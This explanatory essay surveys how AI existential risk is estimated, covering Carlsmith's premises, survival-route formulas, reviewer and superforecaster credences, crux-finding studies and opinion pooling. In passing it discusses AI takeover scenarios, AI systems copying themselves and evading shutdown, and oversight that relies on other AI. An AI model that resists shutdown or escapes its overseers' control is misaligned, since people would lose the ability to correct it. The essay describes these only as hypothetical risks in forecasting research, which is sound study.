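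Carlsmith and Soares differ most over whether unsafe systems, once deployed, would disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith gives this a 20% chance and Soares 95%. Soares expects advanced AI to be able to design weapons mostly by thinking well, such as tiny machines that spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. Carlsmith finds AI takeover scenarios harder to construct without such technologies. Rewording the premises in terms of survival would not resolve that disagreement.

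### How one safeguard affects another

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises the formula for treating survival as a linear sequence of safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues take their approach from the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which an accident happens only if a hazard passes through a hole in every layer of protection. Grossi objects that accidents in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between parts, so safety is a property of the whole system.

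Grossi's main example is that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. He starts with 50% for every route and assumes that half of the chance for oversight comes from methods that need aligned AI. If alignment fails, oversight then has only a 25% chance of working, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.375% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75). If instead a third of the methods need aligned AI, a third need a successful ban, and a third need neither, the risk is about 10.4%.

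Grossi accepts that none of this changes the formula, which already uses the chance of oversight failing given that alignment has failed. Someone who properly assumed that alignment had failed and still estimated 50% has nothing to correct. Grossi's figures are also inconsistent. He assumes that successful alignment always provides AI-based oversight, so if alignment has a 50% chance, AI-based oversight must have at least that chance too, and can't account for only half of an overall 50% chance of oversight. His example is still a useful warning to anyone who would enter 50% for oversight without supposing that alignment has failed.

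The effect of bans on later safety is harder to account for. Grossi imagines an accident after which governments attempt a ban and funding for AI research dries up. A powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people are less able to control it because their methods are out of date. It may also treat the attempted ban as evidence that humanity is a threat to it. Grossi calls this kind of doubt about a choice's consequences "option uncertainty".

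Trying to secure one way of surviving can raise the overall risk if a failed attempt makes the other ways less likely to work. In an invented example with no technical plateau, a ban has a 10% chance of succeeding without a serious attempt at one, and if there is no ban, there is a 30% chance that alignment and oversight both fail. The risk of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. A serious attempt raises the chance of a ban to 30%, but if the attempt fails, the chance that alignment and oversight both fail is 45%. The risk is then 0.7 × 0.45, or 31.5%, so the attempt adds 4.5 percentage points to the risk even though it makes a ban more likely.

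A reader who thinks governments are as likely as not to make the attempt can average the two figures and put the risk at about 29%. The formula can therefore represent her overall credence. But if she advises a government on whether to try, she needs a separate calculation for each choice, because changing only the chance of a ban and keeping the other credences fixed would give the wrong answer.

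### Routes missing from the list

Grossi also distinguishes risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. One source of uncertainty is that nobody knows whether the four routes cover every way to survive. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding an option for "other survival stories", but Grossi doubts that anyone can give it a sensible probability. A person with no idea might choose 50%, which would halve the estimated risk from 6.25% to 3.125%. If she learned that the option contained four equally possible routes and gave each of them 50%, the estimate would fall to 0.39%. He concludes that any figure for the risk depends on an assumption about these unknown routes.

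The fall to 0.39% is questionable, because learning that a category has four parts doesn't by itself make it more likely that one of them will work. If the reader still gives the category a 50% chance and treats the four parts alike, each has about a 16% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, and the risk stays at 3.125%. The starting figure of 50% is still arbitrary, so this answers only part of Grossi's objection.

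Dung's example of a missing route is a "multipolar" future, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and none can take over because the others would stop it. Some or all of them could be misaligned and beyond human control. Cappelen and colleagues briefly mention a stable conflict between misaligned systems as a limiting case of oversight, but Dung points out that they define oversight as people detecting and disabling dangerous systems. A wider definition wouldn't solve the problem, because an estimate for oversight reflects only the scenarios that the person making it has thought about.

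Dung concludes from this that the survival method gives an upper bound on the risk, while an argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound because it omits some routes to catastrophe. He recommends using both. Suppose that, in the alignment fan's 1,000 futures, rivalry between AI systems saves humanity in 36 of the 216 where the four routes fail. AI then destroys humanity in the other 180, so the risk under these beliefs is 18%. If misaligned AI is responsible in 130 of those futures and human misuse in 50, an argument that covers only misalignment gives 13%. The 18% risk lies between this lower bound and the upper bound of 21.6%. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

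Cappelen and colleagues accept multipolar futures as a fifth route and agree that their method gives an upper bound. They doubt that the method overestimates the risk by much, and compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but you know enough about why people miss parties for your estimate to be fairly reliable.

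The comparison is weaker than it looks because people have seen friends miss parties but have no experience of surviving extremely powerful AI. An upper bound also can't support the claim that the risk is at least 5%. A 20% chance of survival by some other route is enough to lower the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 5%.

It is also unclear how much safety a multipolar future would offer. Cappelen and colleagues consider a simple model. If, for example, any given superintelligent AI has a 30% chance of being aligned and there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, about 30% of them are aligned and secure roughly that share of resources, so humanity survives. But the systems might fight instead, the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone, or alignment might make a system less capable and weaken its bargaining position.

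### Gradual damage and precaution

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) argues that the four routes suit sudden disasters better than gradual ones. She uses the distinction in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) between decisive risks, such as nuclear war, which involve an abrupt event, and accumulative risks, which build up as connected systems grow fragile, until a shock sets off a collapse. Her example of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis in which banks reduce their cash reserves for years without obvious harm before one failure spreads to the rest.

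If AI makes politics, the economy and the military fragile in this way, a technical plateau may come too late to save humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such a case would not count as a technical plateau under their definition, because even fairly weak AI systems that cause human extinction over several centuries are powerful enough to threaten humanity. This keeps the formula correct but makes a technical plateau harder to achieve. A moderate optimist who had considered only limits on superintelligence might then lower his credence in a plateau from 50% to 40%, which would raise his risk estimate to 7.5%.

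Vredenburgh would also count a future in which people survive with extremely low wellbeing as an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition leaves this out, but doubt that including it would change the estimate much. They think an AI that competed with people for resources and pushed them to bare subsistence would probably have reason to push them below it, causing extinction.

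Vredenburgh's remaining objection concerns the chance of a ban. Under the precautionary principle, a government should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Suppose a regulator will consider 200 AI systems, each of which adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and will block anything that adds 1 point or more. It approves every system, and together they add 10 points. If the regulator had judged all 200 as one decision, it would have blocked them. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge such decisions together or separately, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge them separately, as they have with climate change. Accidents may not prompt a ban either, because a fragile system can absorb shocks until shortly before it collapses.

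Cappelen and colleagues answer that an ideal regulator would consider how each approval affects later ones. If approving one system made 20 more approvals almost inevitable, she should count about 1 point of risk and block the system. They add that the accumulated risk must eventually pass any fixed limit, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

This is a good answer about what regulators ought to do, but the chance of a cultural plateau depends on what they will do, and on that question Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to Vredenburgh's view. If the moderate optimist therefore lowers his credence in a ban from 50% to 30% and leaves his other three credences at 50%, his estimate of the risk rises from 6.25% to 8.75%.

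## Why people who examine the same premises still disagree

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report and put probabilities on its premises. They had the same text, definitions and 2070 deadline, yet their overall probabilities of catastrophe ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible | Strong incentives | Safe ones much harder to build | Over $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
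|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
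| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

A dash means the reviewer gave no separate figure. Soares used the three-premise version and gave a single credence of 95% to everything after deployment. The overall figures are the reviewers' own and may differ from the product of their credences. The second anonymous reviewer may have misread the last premise.

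Reviewers who agree on the overall risk can still disagree about the premises. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% probability to APS systems being feasible by 2070, but 95% to serious damage if the earlier premises hold. The anonymous reviewer gave 90% to feasibility and 10% to the damage, reasoning that early warnings would probably prevent large failures. If developers built an APS system tomorrow, Wallace's other credences would imply a risk of about 17%, compared with only 2.5% for the anonymous reviewer's.

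### Dividing a gap between the premises

Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%. The philosopher David Thorstad's multiply to 0.000022%, about two million times less. The ratio between the two estimates is the product of the ratios at each premise. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which gives each premise a share of the gap. Kokotajlo's credence in the third premise, on the difficulty of building safe systems, is 750 times Thorstad's, which accounts for 46% of the gap (2.88 of 6.30 in base-10 logarithms).

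| Premise | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 77% | 75% | 1.03 | under 1% |
| Strong incentives | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 10% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 75% | 0.1% | 750 | 46% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 30% | 3 | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 0.5% | 190 | 36% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 | 0% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for about four fifths of the gap. On alignment, Thorstad wanted a stronger argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. He also doubted that humanity would be disempowered permanently. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult, could think of many ways the world might miss clear warnings, and expected civilisation to respond poorly to them.

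The gap between Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's estimates can't be divided into percentage points for each premise. If Kokotajlo adopted Thorstad's credence in alignment difficulty and kept his own for the other five premises, his 44% estimate would fall to 0.06%. If he adopted only Thorstad's credence in disempowerment, it would fall to 0.2%. Either change alone removes nearly all of the 44 points, so the two premises' shares of the gap would add up to almost 200%.

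The log scale also has a weakness, because its results depend heavily on exactly how small the small credences are. If Thorstad had given alignment difficulty 1% instead of 0.1%, its share would drop from 46% to 35%, and few people can tell by introspection which of those two credences they hold. The disagreement also goes beyond these two premises. If Thorstad adopted Kokotajlo's credences in both, he would arrive at about 3%, still far below 44%.

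### Where the superforecasters differ from Carlsmith

The superforecasters Good Judgment surveyed were more confident than Carlsmith in each of the first three premises but gave a much lower overall probability.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, product so far | Superforecasters, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
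| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

On these figures, the superforecasters are twice as confident as Carlsmith that companies will be able and eager to build APS systems and will find safe ones much harder to make. But they are far less confident that the last three premises all hold. Their credences in those premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. On a log scale, the disempowerment premise accounts for just over half of that difference, and the other two for about a quarter each.

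Multiplying the median estimates for each premise can mislead, so it is fairer to compare Carlsmith's estimate with the superforecasters' direct estimates of the probability that all six premises are true. The median of those was 1%, about a fifth of Carlsmith's estimate.

Their 40% for the last premise also reflects a different kind of disagreement from the rest. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, so a good forecasting record would not help much in deciding who is right.

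### The 2022 tournament and its follow-up

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced a similar split. AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Specialists also gave higher figures than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI. The gap remained after the debate, even though the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

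The blogger Scott Alexander, a critic of the tournament, suspected that participants still disagreed because many had never met the arguments about AI extinction before and could not absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other topics. Other critics complained that discussion within the teams had tailed off.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive project that the tournament's organisers ran in April and May 2023, partly to test this explanation. They recruited eleven "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two specialists), who had given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven participants were "concerned", mostly AI safety researchers whom the organisers expected to give existential catastrophe a probability above 10%. Open Philanthropy funded the project,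 and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks, participants debated on an online forum and met for video calls, usually with a moderator. On each call, a sceptic and a concerned participant were asked to summarise each other's views and suggest cruxes, which are questions whose answers would considerably change someone's credence. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

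The forecasters were predicting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's, because a large population that had permanently lost control to AI would not count.

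| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Little of even this modest convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates on reflection and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while its median rose. Because the organisers chose people whose views were already far apart, the result can't show how often debate changes the minds of people with less settled views.

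### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: poor engagement or understanding, different expectations about the years to 2030, different expectations about the longer term, and different worldviews.

They found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed because they understood each other's arguments poorly. In a survey at the end, each participant listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. For the sceptical side, both groups listed arguments such as that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for extinction risk is theoretical. For the concerned side, both included that alignment is a hard technical problem, that AI progress has been fast, and that competition makes developers careless.

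A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its project pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned case leaves out a claim on the concerned participants' own list, that survival would need many things to go right. Soares makes this argument when he calls ruin disjunctive, and it largely determines which outcome a person thinks needs explaining. The sceptics may have understood each argument about alignment or incentives without adopting, even temporarily, the framing that makes those arguments add up to a high probability. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that people may be able to summarise an argument without understanding it deeply, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

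### Measuring what would change someone's mind

If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, their estimates of catastrophe should converge once they agree on what will happen in those years. To test this, the organisers and participants thought of about 250 questions that might be cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each, they gave the probability that the answer would be yes by 2030, and their credence in an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was yes. The law of total probability then determines their credence if the answer is no.

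The **value of information** measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change her credence. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose credence in catastrophe is 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her credence in catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The average size of the change is (0.35 × 8) + (0.65 × 4.3) = 5.6 percentage points.

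Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this measure. If p is her present credence and q her credence after an answer, the size of the change is:

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0080 for yes and 0.0027 for no, so the value is (0.35 × 0.0080) + (0.65 × 0.0027) ≈ 0.0045, which matches the published figure. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so learning the answer to the crux is worth about 2% as much.

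The **value of discrimination** measures how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow the disagreement between two people. If it is negative, they should expect the answer to push them further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect crux with Alice, who gives extinction a 1% chance, and Bob, who gives it 40%. Both would give extinction 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Almost all of their disagreement would therefore disappear in 2030, when they would know whether the explosion had happened.

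Nothing the participants found came close to that. The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and escape being switched off. For a typical pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
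|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts of a yes answer into a single probability of 22%. Weighted by that probability, the gap after the answer is known averages 21.7 points, about one point less than now. On their logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%, which they convert to 1.2 points.

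Neither of the two need expect exactly that much convergence. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, because a coherent person can't expect evidence to lower her credence on average; if she did, she should lower it already. If Blake's 15% is right, the average gap shrinks to 20.9 points. The measured convergence therefore comes from including the forecast of Blake, the sceptic, who thinks the answer will probably be no. A no would make Yael worry less, but Blake hardly moves either way, so the two would not meet in the middle.

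The question expected to widen the gap most is whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will say by 2030 that their probability of AI catastrophe has halved. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would not change her estimate either way. She also thinks the researchers are very unlikely to change their minds, and when her forecast gets half the weight, the expected gap grows by about a tenth.

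### What each group would find informative

For both groups, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median probability of AI extinction to at least 5%, while the concerned group's was about alignment researchers changing their views. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not update on it at all. One of them explained that if the researchers' reasoning didn't convince him now, a change in their conclusions might not either.

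After that, the sceptics' most informative questions were about weapons capable of causing extinction and visible misbehaviour, such as an AI deliberately swinging a democratic election. The concerned group gave more weight to questions about war between major powers and solutions to the alignment problem. If most careful experts thought an alignment solution should work in principle, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. Some popular topics did not matter to the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth averages 4% a year to 2030 and whether the government requires testing of AI models before release.

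The sceptics' low starting credences also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise her credence to 1%. An event that would greatly raise a sceptic's credence can therefore have little value as a crux, because she thinks it unlikely to happen. Two AI incidents by 2030 with large and growing death tolls would raise the median sceptic's credence from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median sceptic gave such incidents only a 0.25% chance.

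Better forecasting questions may exist. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their credence in AI extinction. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, which eight superforecasters then rated. Questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Even so, the best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths to which governments respond ineffectively, was only about 6% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. As in the adversarial collaboration, the superforecasters were more interested in concrete harms than in progress on alignment, though with eight raters this is weak evidence.

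Both studies rely on people's predictions of how they would react, and nobody will know how good those predictions are until the questions resolve. Language models do badly at a related task. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) found that the cruxes models named in advance had little to do with the points on which their own forecasts later varied.

### Disagreement about the longer term

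Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

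The sceptics gave several reasons to expect such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, much as self-driving cars have struggled with unusual situations. Robotics might lag behind reasoning, and an AI would need physical abilities to take control of resources. Societies might also choose not to deploy powerful systems widely, or find them too expensive. The median sceptic gave this last possibility 20%, against 4% for the concerned group.

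Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a ten-point scale. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause at least one of them:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
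| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree less about longer periods and broader outcomes. In the table, the definition of the outcome seems to affect the disagreement more than the deadline does. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but for the broader set of outcomes by the same date it was less than five times as high. Extending the deadline for the broader set by nearly a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3.

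The narrow definition can't account for the whole disagreement, because the sceptics weren't simply expecting a few survivors in remote places. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, they still gave a median probability of 1%, compared with 32% for the other group.

### Starting assumptions and trust in argument

The remaining explanation is that the groups have different worldviews. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents, which makes the arrival of a more intelligent competitor look very dangerous. This is the reference class problem again, and after eight weeks of argument the groups still disagreed about which comparison to use.

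The concerned participants were also willing to give weight to arguments with many theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics thought such arguments had a poor record and wanted real demonstrations. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference reflects the structure of the debate more than anyone's temperament. A sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, but a person who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will come, and that takes several steps. Another reader replied that this does not make long arguments about the future any more reliable. A third pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, their trust doesn't reflect a general difference in worldview and might be special pleading. The institute lists this question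 for further research.

### Forecasts, causes and values

Another way to locate a disagreement is to break down the arguments people make in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. They paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which produced 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs as contradictory and searched them for the premises responsible. Koçak and colleagues call a clash between premises a root divergence if it doesn't result from another clash in the same pair.

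| Type of premise | Share of root divergences | Share of all premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal ("A leads to B") | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Current facts made up a large part of speakers' arguments, but speakers disagreed about them only half as often as that share would suggest. They disagreed much more than expected about forecasts and causes. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. They also disagree about whether the history of inventing countermeasures to new technologies is a guide to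 a failure that nobody can correct.

These shares describe the guests of one podcast, whose host favours scientific and technical conversation, so people whose objections to AI are mainly moral or political may hardly appear. The speakers in a pair had usually not debated each other, and might have settled some points if they had. Across the whole podcast, 76% of conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models filled in. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they checked only the extraction, not whether the models correctly identified which premises clashed and which clashes were roots.

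Unstated premises matter most for the finding about values, since speakers left more than 40% of their value premises implicit. Koçak and colleagues answer that the adversarial collaboration gave unstated values every chance to emerge and still traced the disagreement to forecasts and causes. This supports the finding less than it seems to, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of an outcome they had already defined, so people with different values could give the same answer. The last premise of Carlsmith's argument does depend on values, and the superforecasters' credence in it was less than half of his.

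A survey by Severin Field raises the possibility that some experts don't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 replies, two thirds of them from academics. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that developers can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

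Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may just as easily seek them out. The adversarial collaboration suggests the first explanation is incomplete, since its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, including background reading on AI risk, and ended at 0.12%. Field's comparison also depends on about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, and on the one in ten people who replied.

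The respondents agreed more than the clusters suggest. About 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. Some must have held both views, which are compatible if they thought the risks were exaggerated but still large enough to work on.

### What would rule out lasting disagreement

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same credences and update them by Bayes' rule, their current credences in a claim must be equal once those credences are common knowledge. This holds even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

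People can infer something about each other's evidence from their credences. Suppose Ann and Ben both start with a credence of 50% in a claim. Ann privately sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the claim and moves to 80%. Ben sees separate evidence that is equally strong against it and moves to 20%. If each knows how the other reasons and what kinds of evidence were available, each can work out from the other's credence what the other must have seen. Both then combine the two pieces of evidence, which cancel out, and return to 50%.

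The participants in the adversarial collaboration knew one another's estimates, but they didn't have the same starting credences. Aumann's theorem requires shared starting credences about the evidence as well as the claim, so both people must agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The participants often disagreed even about whether evidence supported a claim or counted against it. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their credence in catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

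Each person must also believe that the other has updated correctly. If Ann suspects that Ben misjudged his evidence, she can infer much less from his 20% about what he saw. The sceptics who would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers were discounting those researchers' credences for the same reason. If disagreement persists, then at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed, but this doesn't show who is mistaken or how far either person should defer to the other.

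Even people who agree completely about what new evidence means can move further apart in percentage points. The next table updates the two groups' final medians on evidence to which both assign the same likelihood ratio.

| Shared evidence | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Concerned odds divided by sceptics' odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 208 |
| Ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming | 71% | 1.2% | 70.2 | 208 |
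| Ten times as probable if it isn't | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2.4 | 208 |

Evidence that multiplies both groups' odds by ten moves the concerned group from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 71% (10 to 4), and the sceptics from 0.12% (about 1 to 832) to 1.2% (about 1 to 83). Anyone looking only at the percentages would think the evidence had polarised the groups, but the concerned group's odds are still about 208 times the sceptics'. Reassuring evidence of the same strength shrinks the gap to about 2.4 percentage points and leaves that ratio unchanged.

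Shared evidence can bring both groups to similar percentages, but the sceptics need much more of it. To reach 90%, the concerned group would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 36, while the sceptics would need one of about 7,500.

The ratio between two sides' odds changes only when they assign the evidence different likelihood ratios. If METR did find that AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's probability would rise from 0.1% to 1%, multiplying the odds by about ten. The median concerned participant, who already gave such a finding a 25% chance, would keep the same probability of 25%. The gap between them would shrink only from 24.9 to 24 percentage points, but the ratio of their odds would fall from 333 to 33.

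## Combining several people's credences into one

Pooling means turning several people's credences into one by a fixed rule, such as taking the mean or the median. For the twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report, the choice of rule changes the pooled credence by more than a factor of ten.

### Three rules applied to the reviewers

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the credences divided by the number of people. The median is the middle credence when they are in order, or the midpoint of the middle two. For the geometric mean of odds, each credence is converted to odds, all n odds are multiplied together, and the nth root of the product is converted back to a probability. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the same answer.

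The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give a claim probabilities of 10% and 1%. The mean of these probabilities is 5.5%. The experts' odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, and the geometric mean of those odds is the square root of 1/9 × 1/99, or about 1 to 30, which is a probability of 3.2%.

The next table applies the rules to the reviewers' overall figures, counting Soares's "over 77%" as 77% and the second anonymous reviewer's "below 0.001%" as 0.001%.

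| Rule | All twelve | Without the two lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17% | 20% |
| Median | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 7.4% |

The three highest estimates account for 14 of the mean's 17 percentage points. Even if the other eleven reviewers had all said zero, Soares's estimate alone would have kept the mean above 6%. The mean makes sense for someone who thinks that one of the twelve has the right credence but has no idea which. By the law of total probability, she should weight each figure by 1/12, and a small chance that Soares is right is enough to make the risk considerable.

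The median depends on how many people are on each side of it, but not on how far away they are. It would still be 2.8% if Soares had said 99.9% and Thorstad had said 0%. This is useful if some answers are careless or exaggerated, but a disadvantage if the few people at one end know something the rest don't.

Tiny probabilities have a large effect on the geometric mean of odds. If Thorstad had said 0.002% instead of 0.00002%, the pooled figure would rise from 1.3% to 1.9%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. If he had said zero, the pooled figure would be zero whatever anyone else thought. The rule therefore suits people who can tell one in fifty thousand from one in five million, and the experiments with the 1-in-X format suggest that many respondents can't.

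Excluding the two reviewers with the lowest estimates requires a reason other than that their estimates are low. The second anonymous reviewer may have misread the last premise, which is a reason to exclude that review, and excluding it raises the geometric figure to 2.4%. But nobody has suggested that Thorstad misread anything. A reader who excludes the two lowest estimates because extreme answers are unreliable should also exclude the two highest, which makes the figure 3.3%.

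In large comparisons on questions with known answers, the geometric mean of odds has tended to be more accurate than the mean and the median, but nobody can run the same comparison on existential catastrophes.

### Shared and private evidence

All three rules give 20% if everyone says 20%. Whether that is right depends on why people agree. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish people who have interpreted the same information from people who each have private information. If several climate experts each started well below 90% and reached it on separate evidence, their combined evidence supports a figure above 90%.

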